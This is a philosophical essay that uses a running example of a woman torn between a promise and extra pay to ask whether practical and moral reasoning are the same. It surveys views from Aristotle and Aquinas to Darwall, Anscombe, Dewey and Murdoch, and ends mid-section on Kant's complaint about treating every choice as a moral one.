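# Practical reasoning and moral reasoning: whether they are the same, and whether a model of ordinary human thinking would be morally competent

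## What is being asked when people ask whether practical and moral reasoning are the same?

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, from which bus to catch to whether to emigrate. It normally ends in an intention or an action. Moral reasoning is reasoning about what is morally right, wrong, good or bad, or about what to do given those judgments. The two overlap when, for example, someone considers whether to report a colleague's theft. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how far they overlap. Some think moral reasoning is one part of practical reasoning, some think all practical reasoning is moral reasoning when done properly, and some think moral reasoning is a kind of thinking with its own rules. Psychologists and neuroscientists have also asked whether the mind uses the same processes for moral choices as for other choices.

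Suppose Ruth has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Thursday her manager offers her a shift that day at double pay, and she needs the money. Someone who asks whether Ruth is doing one kind of reasoning or two could be asking whether every choice has a moral side, as hers does; whether judging that she ought to help is already deciding to help; whether she would be reasoning badly if she took the shift; or whether her brain treats the promise differently from the pay. Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit someone to answering yes to the others.

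### Practical, theoretical and moral reasoning

Practical reasoning is usually contrasted with theoretical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) suggests that both answer to norms, but theoretical reasoning concerns what to believe and practical reasoning concerns what to do. Reasons for belief are normally pieces of evidence, while reasons for action are the considerations that make an action worth doing. The entry suggests that this contrast is arguably better than one between reasoning about facts and their explanation and reasoning about what people ought to do.

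When Ruth works out from the forecast that it will rain on Saturday, she forms a belief, which she should drop if the forecast changes. When she works out whether to turn up that day to help someone move, she forms an intention, and new facts bear on it differently. Noticing on Friday that she hasn't yet helped anybody move gives her no reason to drop the intention, because an intention is something to be carried out.

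Aristotle gave the standard illustration of practical reasoning in *On the Motion of Animals*. Philosophers call the pattern a practical syllogism, by analogy with the two-premise arguments of his logic. Lightly paraphrased, it runs:

1. I need a covering.
2. A coat is a covering.
3. So I need a coat.
4. Whatever I need, I ought to make.
5. So I make a coat.

The last line reports something the person does. Aristotle holds that the conclusion of such an argument is the action itself, whereas the conclusion of a theoretical argument is a truth the thinker comes to see. Some premises are about what is good and others about what is possible, and the person starts with whichever step must come first, such as finding the cloth. Aristotle never used the term "practical syllogism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) reads the passage as an account of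 what sets an animal moving when it perceives something it wants, whereas a long tradition treats it as a model of deliberation.

Philosophers still disagree about what the conclusion of practical reasoning is. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, Joseph Raz holds that practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, after which there is nothing left to reason about. John Broome thinks it ends in an intention. Jonathan Dancy and Sergio Tenenbaum think it can end directly in an action, which is the view most readers ascribe to Aristotle.

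Aristotle's fourth line contains an "ought" that is hard to read as moral. People make such judgements constantly. In *Ethics and Practical Reasoning* (2017), Silverstein gives the example of knowing that he ought to have lunch at home tomorrow because he overeats in restaurants, money is tight, and he has what he needs for a favourite sandwich. A judgement about what one ought to do or has most reason to do is a normative judgement, whether or not it involves morality. Silverstein follows Bernard Williams in calling such judgements "ethical", which can mislead readers who take the word to mean "moral". Prudence, which is reasoning about one's own good over time, also produces normative judgements. Ruth makes one if she concludes that she ought to take the shift because the winter will be expensive.

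Whether moral reasoning counts as practical reasoning depends partly on how it is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003, revised 2018) treats it as a kind of practical reasoning, aimed at deciding what to do, and sets aside purely theoretical thinking about ethics. That suits the entry's purpose, but people also make moral judgements about the dead and about characters in novels, when they have nothing to decide. Even on the narrower definition, the entry stays neutral on how much moral reasoning differs from other practical reasoning, because the major moral theories disagree. Aristotle may have thought that virtuous and vicious people reason in the same way and differ only in the goods they pursue. Readers of Kant have found a difference in form, because prudence aims at one's own happiness, while moral reasoning tests whether one's maxim (roughly, the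 intention on which one acts) could hold as a law for everybody.

### Rationality and normativity

The ambiguity of the phrase "practical reason" has caused a good deal of confusion. Broome, in *Practical reason* (2021), separates two meanings. The first is rationality, a property of a person's mind that depends on how her beliefs, intentions and other attitudes fit together. The second is normativity, Broome's name for what a person's reasons, taken together, require of her.

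Suppose someone intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin. If the glass holds petrol, she ought not to intend to drink it. But if her mind is just as it would be if the glass held gin, she is equally rational in both cases. In Broome's other example, a homeowner who ought to insure her house fills in the form and pays the premium. But according to the small print, the policy covers only houses with slate, tile or metal roofs, and hers is cedar shingle. She has therefore not insured her house as she ought, although she would have done so, with the same state of mind, had the clause been missing.

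Ruth can go wrong in both respects on Saturday. If she believes that she ought, all things considered, to help her friend, but intends to work instead, her intention conflicts with her belief. Broome counts this as irrational even if her belief about what she ought to do is mistaken. Suppose instead that the friend has hired a removal firm, no longer wants help, and has forgotten to tell her. What Ruth has most reason to do may well have changed, but she is no less rational than before, because nothing in her mind has changed.

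Some philosophers reject the distinction. Errol Lord holds that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one is in a position to know. If a card on the counter says that a glass contains petrol, someone who drinks from the glass without reading the card is irrational on this view. Broome replies that she would then be just as irrational if the unread card said "gin", because her state of mind would be the same.

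Another way to close the gap is to make what a person ought to do depend on her evidence. Broome replies that people ought to do things in the world, such as insure their houses, and whether they succeed does not depend on their minds alone. That seems right about rationality as people ordinarily understand it. Broome allows that a Kantian notion of Reason, which has authority over people much as the law does, might coincide with normativity. But he thinks showing this would take the Kantian a lot of work, and that Reason in this sense would be far from the ordinary property of rationality.

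The distinction matters when someone claims that practical reason requires people to be moral. The claim could mean that an immoral person's attitudes are incoherent, or that she acts against the balance of reasons even if her attitudes are coherent. Evidence for one reading is not automatically evidence for the other. Broome lists morality, prudence and the law as sources of reasons, and calls morality only a part of normativity. On that view, someone would still have to show that moral reasons always outweigh the others.

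### How people reason and how they ought to reason

Research in moral psychology mostly describes how people make moral judgements. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral conclusions by quick, emotionally charged intuition and then, like lawyers, build a case for them. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, treats this as an account of how moral judgement works and notes that Haidt does not say how it ought to work.

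Suppose a scientist could record everything that happens in Ruth's head on Thursday evening: a pang at the thought of her friend alone with a sofa on the stairs, a quick sum about the pay, and the conclusion that she ought to help. Gibbard thinks this record could be complete without containing any fact that her conclusion is correct. He draws on G. E. Moore, who argued a century earlier that two people could agree on every finding of empirical science and still disagree morally. They might disagree, for instance, about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, and the one who is wrong need not have missed a fact, misunderstood a concept or made a logical error. Gibbard acknowledges that some philosophers think morality falls within the scope of science. They would still have to explain how Ruth could work out whether to go from a description of her thinking alone.

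The psychology is still relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning reports that people often cannot defend their moral intuitions, and that their judgments about hypothetical cases change with the order in which they read them. Professional philosophers show the same weakness. The entry allows that such findings may one day change the standards for good moral reasoning, but said in 2018 that they had not yet done so. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* describes a sharper dispute, in which Joshua Greene and Patricia Churchland maintain that empirical evidence could resolve old ethical debates and Selim Berker denies that neuroscience has any normative significance.

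A moderate position lies between them. If Ruth's verdict depends on whether she thinks of the rent before or after her friend, she has a reason to trust it less. But this inference assumes that the order of her thoughts has no bearing on what she ought to do, and no experiment establishes that.

### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand, the question whether practical and moral reasoning are the same breaks up into four claims.

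- The scope claim: every choice is open to moral assessment.
- The identity claim: deciding what to do is the same thing as judging what one ought to do.
- The authority claim: correct practical reasoning requires a person to act morally.
- The mechanism claim: moral thinking runs on the same mental processes as other decision making.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions within moral rationalism, the view that reason is the key to morality. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), a collection of essays, separates four theses, including the psychological thesis that reason is the source of moral judgement and the normative thesis that moral requirements entail valid reasons for action.

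Almost everyone would agree that Ruth's promise makes her choice a moral one, so defenders and opponents of the scope claim disagree about her case only if we remove the promise. Suppose she had promised nothing and was merely deciding whether to work on Saturday or stay in bed. A defender would say that her choice was still open to moral assessment, even if the assessment was that either option was fine, while an opponent would say that morality had nothing to do with it.

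If the identity claim is true, Ruth decides to help in concluding that, all things considered, she ought to help. If it is false, she can know what she ought to do and still have to decide whether to do it. This "ought" is the general one, which also covers Silverstein's lunch, so the identity claim alone does not make all practical reasoning moral. That would also require the premise that what a person ought to do, all things considered, is always what she morally ought to do.

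Suppose next that it would be wrong for Ruth to break her promise for the money. According to the authority claim, if she sees this and takes the shift anyway, she has made a mistake in practical reasoning as well as wronging her friend. Someone who rejects the claim can agree that she acted wrongly but deny that she reasoned badly.

Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that someone who has promised to drive a person to the airport does not ordinarily weigh the promise against other attractive uses of the afternoon. The promise limits the options from the start. If Ruth's promise works this way, double pay by itself is not the right kind of reason to weigh against it, though an injured child might be.

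The mechanism claim is about what goes on in Ruth's head, not what she ought to do. One could test it by comparing her Saturday decision with a choice between two shifts at different rates of pay, and looking for processes that occur in only one of them. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* presents the issue as whether moral thinking is a separate domain or an extension of general cognition. Its examples are judging whether killing is worse than stealing and whether a motorbike is larger than a mountain bike. Experiments can test the mechanism claim directly, but not the claims about scope and authority.

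### Who accepts what

The claims are independent, as philosophers' positions show. In *Human Morality* (1992), Scheffler defends the scope claim but doubts overridingness, the thesis that it is never rational to knowingly do what morality forbids. Overridingness is a strong form of the authority claim. A weaker form is that moral requirements always provide some reason to comply, which prudence might outweigh. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick accepted both morality and prudence as rational and concluded, with regret, that they often conflict.

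Gibbard accepts the identity claim that thinking about what one ought to do amounts to thinking about what to do, except in ties. When two options are equally good, a person still has to pick one after her normative thinking is finished. He gives a separate account of moral wrongness, on which to think an act wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. He leaves open whether someone set against an act in this way must always plan, all things considered, not to do it. His position in the lecture is therefore consistent with Ruth judging that taking the shift would be wrong and that she ought, all things considered, to take it. In making the second judgment, she would have decided to take it.

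Silverstein rejects the identity claim, which he describes as perhaps the most common view among philosophers. He counts Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon among those who also reject it but insist that a person who acts against her own judgement of what she ought to do is irrational. On their view, deciding and judging are distinct but linked by a rational requirement. That requirement does not mention morality, so it leaves the authority claim undecided.

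On the mechanism claim, Greene (2014) argues in *The rise of moral cognition* that morality is unified at the level of function, meaning that moral thoughts belong together because of what they do. This fits well with the idea that they have no mechanism of their own, but it does not settle whether Ruth would be reasoning badly if she took the shift. A single weighing process could lead her to choose either the promise or the pay, depending on how much each matters to her. How much each ought to matter is a question about reasons.

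## What makes a reason moral rather than merely practical?

Ruth's promise and the double pay are both reasons that bear on what she should do on Saturday, but most people would call only the promise a moral reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason moral, and how much of practical reasoning counts as moral depends on which answer is right.

Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, introduces the problem with the example of an umbrella. The likelihood of rain is a reason to take one, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason not to. Both are matters of comfort and convenience. But if the only umbrella available belongs to somebody else, taking it may be theft, and the owner would have good cause to resent it. Classing these further considerations as moral does not explain what they have in common.

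Kant's description of moral requirements as categorical suggests that a reason is moral if it applies to a person whatever she wants. Darwall replies that many other reasons do so too. If knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake, everyone has a reason to promote it, yet it hardly seems wrong to leave that to others. Prudential reasons also apply whatever a person wants. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, people could get a greater reward by waiting. Some did not want to wait, but they still had a prudential reason to.

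### Punishment and blame

In *A System of Logic*, Mill treats morality as one part of what he calls the Art of Life. Every practical art starts from an aim that no science supplies. Builders assume that buildings are desirable, and doctors assume that curing disease is. Science can tell them how to achieve these aims, but people need the Art of Life to decide which aims are worth pursuing and which should give way when they conflict. Besides morality, which deals with the right, it includes prudence (or policy), which deals with the expedient, and aesthetics, which deals with the beautiful or noble.

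Mill argues that the departments must share one ultimate standard. If there were several, one might approve an act that another condemned, and people would need a further principle to decide between them. His standard is the happiness of all sentient beings. The same standard justifies Ruth's savings and a handsome staircase, so serving happiness cannot be what makes a reason moral. Fletcher makes this point in *Mill's Art of Life* (2017) against readers who take Mill's principle of utility to be a theory of right action. Mill complained that Jeremy Bentham, the earlier utilitarian, treated the moral view of actions as if it were the only one.

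In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that people call an act wrong only if they think the person who does it ought to be punished, whether by the law, by public opinion or by her own conscience. He used this test to distinguish morality from other practical concerns. A duty, in his view, is something that others may exact from a person like a debt.

Ruth's promise passes this test. If she takes the shift, her friend can fairly reproach her, and she can fairly reproach herself. If she keeps the promise and also offers to come back on Sunday to paint the new flat, her friend will admire her, but could not have complained if she had not offered, so painting the flat was not her duty.

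The difficulty lies in the phrase "ought to suffer some punishment". Suppose Ruth breaks her promise, and the friend moves abroad and forgets about it. Her guilt would do nobody any good. If people should feel guilt only when it is useful, she ought not to feel it, and by Mill's test she seems to have done nothing wrong. Hooker, in *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, connects wrongness with the appropriateness of guilt, resentment and indignation, and observes that anyone who judges these feelings by their usefulness rejects the connection. The most prominent to reject it are act-consequentialists such as Sidgwick and J. J. C. Smart, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. To keep the test, one has to say that Ruth deserves to feel guilty even if her guilt is useless.

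Fletcher finds a related puzzle in Mill, who believed both in utility and in the punishment test, even though an act can fail to produce the most happiness without deserving punishment. Fletcher suggests that Mill was using the test to explain what people mean when they judge an act wrong, as opposed to imprudent or ugly, and not to tell them which acts are wrong. Two people could then accept the test and still disagree about whether Ruth may take the shift.

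Mill defined wrongness in terms of punishment, and Gibbard defines it in terms of guilt and resentment instead. Darwall's version allows for excuses. He holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is the kind of act a person would deserve blame for doing without an adequate excuse. If Ruth stays at home to look after an injured child, she has a justification, and her act is not wrong. If a new medicine makes her sleep through her alarm, it is still wrong to leave her friend waiting, but she may have an excuse, in which case her friend should not blame her.

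Darwall argues that "morally obligatory" cannot mean "most favoured by moral reasons", because people can coherently disagree about whether the act that moral reasons most favour is obligatory. Suppose Ruth could do the most good by giving away nearly everything she earns. An act-consequentialist thinks it wrong for her to keep the money. Scheffler, in a book earlier than *Human Morality*, allowed people to decline sacrifices that are too great. He could agree that morality most recommends giving the money away but deny that Ruth would do wrong by keeping it.

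Darwall therefore takes a moral reason to be a fact that tends to make an act obligatory, even if something else prevents it from being obligatory in the end. The friend's need for a painter can count as a moral reason, because need tends to create obligations and only the burden on Ruth prevents one here. An unexpected present for a friend who needs nothing is harder to explain this way. Nothing tends to make buying it obligatory, but many people would call the kindness behind it morally good. Mill could class it as noble. Someone who wants all kindness to count as moral will find the blame test too narrow.

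Explaining morality in terms of blame also risks circularity. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, points out that people find fault with all sorts of things, including the design of a machine. If we exclude these cases by specifying moral blame, we are using the word we set out to explain. Darwall partly answers this objection because he means a particular kind of blame, in which one person demands that another answer for her conduct, and nobody makes that demand of a machine. But people also resent things they have no business resenting, such as a colleague's deserved promotion, so we still have to explain when resentment is warranted. If we can only say that moral wrongs warrant it, the explanation is circular again.

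### The form of the judgement

Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, sorts the features that philosophers attribute to morality into the formal and the material. Material features concern what a judgement is about, such as benefit and harm. Formal features concern how it works, whatever it is about. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare relied on three formal ones:

- Moral judgements are universalizable. If Ruth thinks she may drop her promise for double pay, she must think the same of her friend in a situation that is alike in every relevant respect.
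- They are prescriptive. To accept one sincerely is to be set to act on it, so that for Hare judging comes close to deciding.
- They are overriding. The person lets them prevail over her other principles.

"Overriding" here describes how someone treats her own judgement. Overridingness, by contrast, is a thesis about what it is rational to do.

If Ruth concludes that anyone who has made such a promise ought to keep it, and turns up on Saturday despite wanting the money, her judgement has all three features. She might instead judge that anyone facing an expensive winter ought to take double pay when it is offered. That judgement is also universal and prescribes an action, so only the third feature, prevailing over other judgements, separates it from a moral one. If Ruth always lets such judgements prevail, then prudence counts as her morality on this account. Some people would accept that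 as a description of an egoist, while others would say that an egoist has no morality.

Hare's features also allow judgements with very odd content to count as moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes someone brought up to believe that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. He does seem to have a moral opinion, however silly, which counts in Hare's favour.

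Hare has more trouble with the person who says "I know it's wrong, but I don't care" and means it. Her judgement does not override anything, so on Hare's account it is not a moral judgement in the full sense, and perhaps she is only reporting what other people call wrong. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, argues against the related view that moral reasons outweigh all others by definition. People can seriously ask why they should do the morally right thing and conclude that they lack sufficient reason to. They may be mistaken without misusing the word "moral". If that is right, a judgement can be moral without overriding a person's other judgements.

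### Benefit and harm

Philippa Foot argued against purely formal definitions in "Moral Beliefs" (1958), holding that moral judgements must connect with human good and harm. Someone might prescribe regular hand-clasping for everybody and let nothing take priority over it, but others could not make sense of this as a moral principle until he explained what good it did. William Frankena observed that the codes people regard as moralities normally include avoiding and preventing harm to others. Kurt Baier thought that morality aims at the good of everyone alike.

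Finlay defends a stricter version, on which morality concerns only the interests of other people. He imagines someone in a crowded, burning building who holds back from the exit so that others can escape. We might call this foolish, but it would be absurd to call it immoral. If morality told people to balance their own interests against those of others, giving up too much would be as wrong as taking too much. Finlay thinks that in ordinary usage taking too much is wrong, but giving up too much is not, unless it harms a third party. He allows that people may have a duty to look after themselves, but only because others depend on them.

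Kant's view conflicts with Finlay's definition, because Kant thought that people have duties to themselves, such as a duty to develop their talents. If a gifted pianist with no dependants gives up music out of laziness, anyone who thinks this morally wrong, and not just a pity, must reject the definition. Finlay would probably reply that the critic has confused a wasted life with a wrong one. But they disagree about whether wasting one's own life is wrong, and it seems odd to let a definition settle that.

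A concern with other people's good can also be too slight to count as a moral reason. Ruth is choosing a scarf for her aunt, who likes blue a little better than green. That preference is a reason to buy the blue one, and it is entirely about her aunt's good. It is a moral reason on Finlay's definition but not on the blame test, because nobody could resent Ruth for buying the green one.

The man who condemns shorts is also a problem for content definitions, as are people who condemn flag-burning while agreeing that it harms nobody, because they are all making moral judgements, even if mistaken ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that some group or person actually accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. The entry compares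 this to food. People have eaten all kinds of indigestible things as food, and those things have little in common, but one can still ask what it would be rational to regard as food. Likewise, content may be a poor guide to which opinions people hold as moral opinions, but a much better guide to which considerations really are moral reasons.

### A code that rational people would endorse

The normative sense of morality does not separate it from prudence, because all rational people might also endorse a code of prudence. Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, added the conditions that morality is an informal public system and that it aims to lessen harm. A system is public if everyone it applies to can know it and would not be irrational to follow it. It is informal if it has no authoritative judges and no procedure that settles every question. Professional basketball is formal, because the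 referee decides what counts as a foul. A casual game in the park is informal, but players can quit if they dislike the rules, whereas a rational person cannot quit morality.

In Gert's version, morality is the system that all rational people would advocate, and a person can advocate a rule without intending to follow it. Ruth relies on other people's promises, so she might have every reason to want them kept and might support a rule against breaking them. That rule is therefore a moral one. She may also think it sensible for everyone to save for the winter, but she has little reason to want a rule that holds strangers accountable for not saving.

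Gert held that acting morally is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. His definition allows for this, because a rational person can endorse a system without being rationally required to obey it on every occasion. A serious worry is that the definition can be no clearer than the idea of rationality it uses. Whether the code includes Kant's duties to oneself depends on whether every rational person would endorse them, and philosophers who disagree about those duties tend to disagree about rationality as well.

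### Doubts about the search

Anscombe thought that philosophers were looking for the meaning of a moral "ought" that no longer had one. She accepted the ordinary "ought". A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil, and in much the same way a man ought not to cheat his creditors. But she thought the word had also acquired a special moral sense, in which it expresses an absolute verdict, like a verdict of guilty. She traced this sense to the belief, shared by Jews, Stoics and Christians, that divine law requires virtue. People kept using the word this way after they stopped believing in a divine lawgiver. Anscombe compared this to a society that still calls people "criminal" after it has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts.

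She also considered what might replace the lawgiver. She rejected a society's norms because they can be vile. She thought Kant's idea of making laws for oneself was absurd, like calling every decision a vote carried by one to nil. She recommended dropping the term "morally wrong" and asking instead whether an act is, for example, untruthful or unjust.

Anscombe's history can be challenged. Thomas Aquinas believed in divine law, but he distinguished what a person owes because a law binds her from what she owes because of the rightness of virtue. If he could use the second idea without meaning the first, there is no obvious reason why an atheist cannot. Mill had already accepted something like Anscombe's account of where the concept came from. He derived the idea of justice from that of law, and pointed out that the Latin *justum* comes from a word for what someone has ordered. But he held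 that the origin of a moral feeling is a separate question from whether it is binding. Darwall offers a different source for the demand. When Ruth's friend blames her, the friend is making the demand.

Even if Anscombe is right, her proposal still distinguishes the promise from the pay. Ruth would ask whether taking the shift is unjust, and Anscombe says that justice concerns actions that relate to someone else. The pay would still be a different kind of reason.

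Bernard Williams accepted that morality has distinctive features but thought that philosophers had exaggerated its importance. *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (Williams, 1985) uses "ethics" for the whole question of how one should live, and "morality", or "the peculiar institution", for a narrower way of thinking that centres on obligation and blame. In this way of thinking, an obligation binds people whether or not they care about it, and only another obligation can release them. *A most peculiar institution* (Taylor, 2012) describes Williams's target as a part of ethics that philosophers have mistaken for the whole.

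Suppose Ruth's brother arrives on Saturday morning after five years abroad and has only that day to spend with her. If she wants to stay with him, the morality system requires her to find a duty to her brother that is stronger than her duty to her friend, or else accept blame. Williams would let her say that seeing him matters more to her, which is an ethical reason but not an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he believed that people's deepest convictions are often closer to ancient Greek ethics than to this system. He also thought the system was a parochial product of secularised Christianity. The anthropologist James Laidlaw disputes that, because many of the system's features are widespread outside the West.

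### Two definitions, two answers

Suppose Ruth, who has no dependants and has made no promises, is wondering whether to leave her job and train as an electrician. She thinks about it for weeks and concludes that anyone with her savings and aptitude ought to take the chance. She is frightened of failing, but she acts on her conclusion and hands in her notice.

On Darwall's account this was only practical reasoning, because no fact she considered tended to make her blameworthy for either choice. On Hare's account she reached a moral judgement, because her conclusion was universal, it prescribed what she went on to do, and she let it override everything else. If Hare's criteria are right, most serious deliberation about how to live is moral reasoning and only whims and minor preferences are not, whereas Darwall's account implies that much serious deliberation is not moral.

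The disagreement is partly about the word "moral", because Hare and Darwall could agree about everything that went through Ruth's mind. Darwall's answer also doesn't refute the scope claim, because judging that nobody could blame Ruth for either staying or leaving is already a moral assessment of her choice.

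## Is every choice a moral choice?

If nobody could blame Ruth for leaving her job or for staying, then morally she was free to do either. The simplest argument for the scope claim extends this to every choice. Whatever a person does is either wrong or not wrong. If it is not wrong, it is permissible, and calling it permissible is a moral assessment. So every choice, including the choice between tea and coffee, can be assessed morally.

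The argument may prove too little, because "not wrong" sometimes means only that the question of wrongness does not arise. A falling branch does nothing wrong, but nobody would say that it was morally free to fall. Similarly, the rules of chess do not forbid a player to wear a scarf, but it would be odd to call wearing one a legal move. An opponent of the scope claim can say that drinking tea is not wrong in this same sense, because moral standards do not apply to it.

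A defender can reply that no change of circumstances would make the branch blameworthy, whereas Ruth would do wrong to drink the tea if she had stolen it, or if a neighbour were calling for help while she waited for the kettle. When she drinks it with a clear conscience, she takes for granted that nothing like that is happening or has happened. This reply seems right, but it shows only that her choice could have been wrong and was not. Several philosophers have defended the stronger claim that whatever a person deliberately does is either good or bad.

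### Aquinas on picking up a straw

Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known argument for the stronger view in the thirteenth century, in the part of his *Summa Theologiae* that New Advent publishes online in English as *The good and evil of human acts, in general*. He begins by sorting actions into kinds according to their objects, meaning roughly what the actions deal with. Giving alms to someone in need is good in kind because its object accords with reason. Stealing is bad in kind because taking what belongs to someone else conflicts with reason. But some actions, such as picking up a straw from the ground or walking in the fields, have objects that neither accord nor conflict with reason, and Aquinas calls these indifferent in kind.

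People only ever perform particular actions, though, at a certain time and for a certain end. Aquinas argues that no particular action is indifferent if it comes from deliberate reason:

1. The goodness of a particular action depends on its circumstances and its end as well as its kind.
2. It belongs to reason to direct actions to an end.
3. Anyone who acts deliberately either directs the action to a due end or does not.
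4. If she does, her action accords with reason and is good.
5. If she does not, her action conflicts with reason and is bad.
6. So every deliberate action is either good or bad.

Suppose Ruth goes for a walk in the fields on Sunday. If she wants to rest after a hard week, her walk is good, because Aquinas counts rest as a proper end for someone who looks after her body in order to live well. If she wants to spy on a neighbour, it is bad. Even a trivial act can have a lofty end. Haldane (2011), in *Is Every Action Morally Significant?*, mentions Brother Lawrence, a seventeenth-century French friar, who said he was happy to pick up a straw from the ground for the love of God.

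The argument covers only actions that come from deliberate reason. A man who strokes his beard without thinking has not performed a human action in Aquinas's strict sense. What he does is indifferent because it is not the kind of thing that can be morally good or bad.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Aquinas considers the objection that a man sometimes does a trivial thing without directing it to either a virtuous or a vicious end. He replies that any end a person deliberately intends belongs to the good of some virtue or the evil of some vice. That is plausible only if the virtues cover the whole of life. If Ruth picks up a straw to see how long it is, no virtue or vice seems to be involved. Aquinas could say that a little curiosity has its place in a good life, but then almost any harmless end would count as due. He seems to have been stricter, since he quotes Pope Gregory the Great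 on idle words, which serve no useful purpose or real need and for which people will have to answer on the day of judgement.

Another of Aquinas's replies shows how broadly he uses "good" and "bad". Aristotle said that a spendthrift is not evil, since he harms nobody but himself. Aquinas answers that Aristotle reserved "evil" for people who hurt others, while Aquinas applies it to everything contrary to right reason. In that sense, wasting one's own money is a moral fault. Finlay, who thinks that morality concerns only other people's interests, would call it foolish but not immoral.

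### Anscombe and Haldane

Anscombe defended a version of Aquinas's conclusion in two papers, "Action, Intention and Double Effect" (1982) and "Good and Bad Human Action". *Human action* (Aucouturier 2022) explains that she took over the medieval distinction between a human action and a mere act of a human being, such as digesting food or idly scratching one's head. Human action is "under the command of reason", but Anscombe understood this more loosely than Aquinas did. The person need not have deliberated, as long as she is capable of deliberation and choice, which babies and animals are not. Sudden impulsive acts and careless omissions therefore count. If Ruth stays up watching films and sleeps past the time she promised to be at her friend's door, her failure to turn up is a voluntary human action, even though she never chose it. It would not be one if she had slept because somebody drugged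 her.

Anscombe held that all human action is moral action, and that every particular human action is good or bad, or both. Her examples include picking a dandelion and throwing a pebble into a stream. These descriptions suggest nothing good or bad, but she thought it a mistake to infer that the actions themselves are neutral. Someone who picks a flower may be stealing it from a garden or taking it to a sick friend. If nothing is wrong with the action, Anscombe counts it as good.

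This default makes Anscombe's view easier to accept than Aquinas's, since Ruth needs no worthy aim in picking her dandelion. It also brings her view close to the argument from permissibility, because many people would describe the actions Anscombe calls good as merely permissible. Someone who reserves "good" for actions with some positive merit could agree with her about everything that happened in the field and still deny that picking the dandelion was either good or bad.

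Anscombe held that all human action is moral, but she also wanted to drop the term "morally wrong". Aucouturier shows that the two views are consistent. Anscombe thought the moral goodness of an action is simply its goodness as a human action, so the word "moral" adds nothing. If four musicians play a Beethoven quartet beautifully at a time when they should not be playing at all, we can say that the playing was good and that it was bad of them to play, and calling it "morally bad" would add no information.

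Haldane suggests that people have trouble picking out the moral part of conduct because all of it is moral. This is a reply to sceptics who look for what makes some conduct moral, fail to find it, and conclude that conduct has no moral dimension for a theory to explain.

He adds that morality can be pervasive without being demanding. In his view, reasons for action ultimately concern promoting or protecting the human good, and their strength depends on how much and how directly they bear on it. Staying dry is a small part of the human good, so the chance of rain gives Ruth only a weak moral reason to take her umbrella, and she does nothing terrible if she leaves it at home.

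### Dewey and Murdoch

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, the American pragmatist John Dewey (1922) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that human life has a proper end. He argues that morals have to do with all activity in which there are alternatives, because one alternative may be better than another. Strictly speaking, he thinks, only action that follows reflection is moral, because people ask which course is better only when they reflect. But he warns against drawing a firm line around such action. Habits get people into difficulties that make them reconsider what they used to do automatically, and considered choices tend to become habits.

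Any act may therefore come up for moral judgement. Ruth, for example, has always switched her phone off at work without thinking about it, but she has to consider it when her father falls ill and cannot reach her. In Dewey's view, even stroking one's beard could become a moral matter, for instance if it unsettled nervous candidates at a job interview.

Dewey also had a practical reason for refusing to make morality a separate part of life. He thought that people who single out a few acts as the moral ones worry a great deal about those and excuse themselves from thinking seriously about the rest. An employer might be scrupulous about bad language but never wonder whether he pays his staff enough. Dewey did not recommend scrutinising everything, however. He thought that how far to carry reflection, and what to leave to habit, was one of its most perplexing problems, and he offered no formula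 for solving it.

Dewey's argument moves quickly from "better" to "morally better". One chess opening is better than another, but a player who picks the worse one has not usually done anything morally questionable. Dewey would deny that there is a separate, moral kind of "better" that the opening could lack. He rejected theories that identify morality with acknowledging the authority of duty, or with pure motives. He will seem to have changed the subject to someone who finds such a theory plausible.

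Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist, thought that focusing on action left out most of moral life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* retells her best-known example. A woman, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, rude and tiresomely juvenile, but never lets it show. Then D moves away or dies, so M has no more chances to treat her well or badly. M begins to suspect that she has been jealous and snobbish. She tries to look again at D as she remembers her, and gradually comes to see her as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch thinks M has been morally active, even though she has made no decision about how to behave and nobody else could tell that anything has happened.

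Murdoch concluded that morality goes on continually, even between explicit moral choices. People's habits of attention, and even what they find funny, belong to what she called a "fabric of being", which they bring to their choices. If someone laughs when a comedian mocks a disabled man, that reflects on her morally, although she did not decide to laugh. Bagnoli (2011), in *The exploration of moral life*, takes Murdoch to be widening the idea of agency to include contemplation that never leads to action.

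If Murdoch is right, the scope claim is too narrow, because it covers only choices. But her example does not show that every choice is a moral one. M's second look at D matters morally because D is another person and M has been unfair to her. When Ruth takes a second look at a crossword clue, she has not been unfair to anyone. Murdoch might still have found something moral in it. She sometimes extended respectful attention beyond people to trees, languages and subjects of study, since anyone who attends to them properly has to stop thinking about herself for a while. The same would be true of the crossword, although its moral interest would usually be slight.

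### Complaints about too much morality

Kant ridiculed people who treat nothing as morally indifferent. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he describes a "fantastically virtuous" man who strews his path with duties like man-traps. He worries about whether to eat meat or fish, or drink beer or wine, even though both agree with him. Kant thought that admitting such petty concerns into the doctrine of virtue would turn the rule of virtue into a tyranny.

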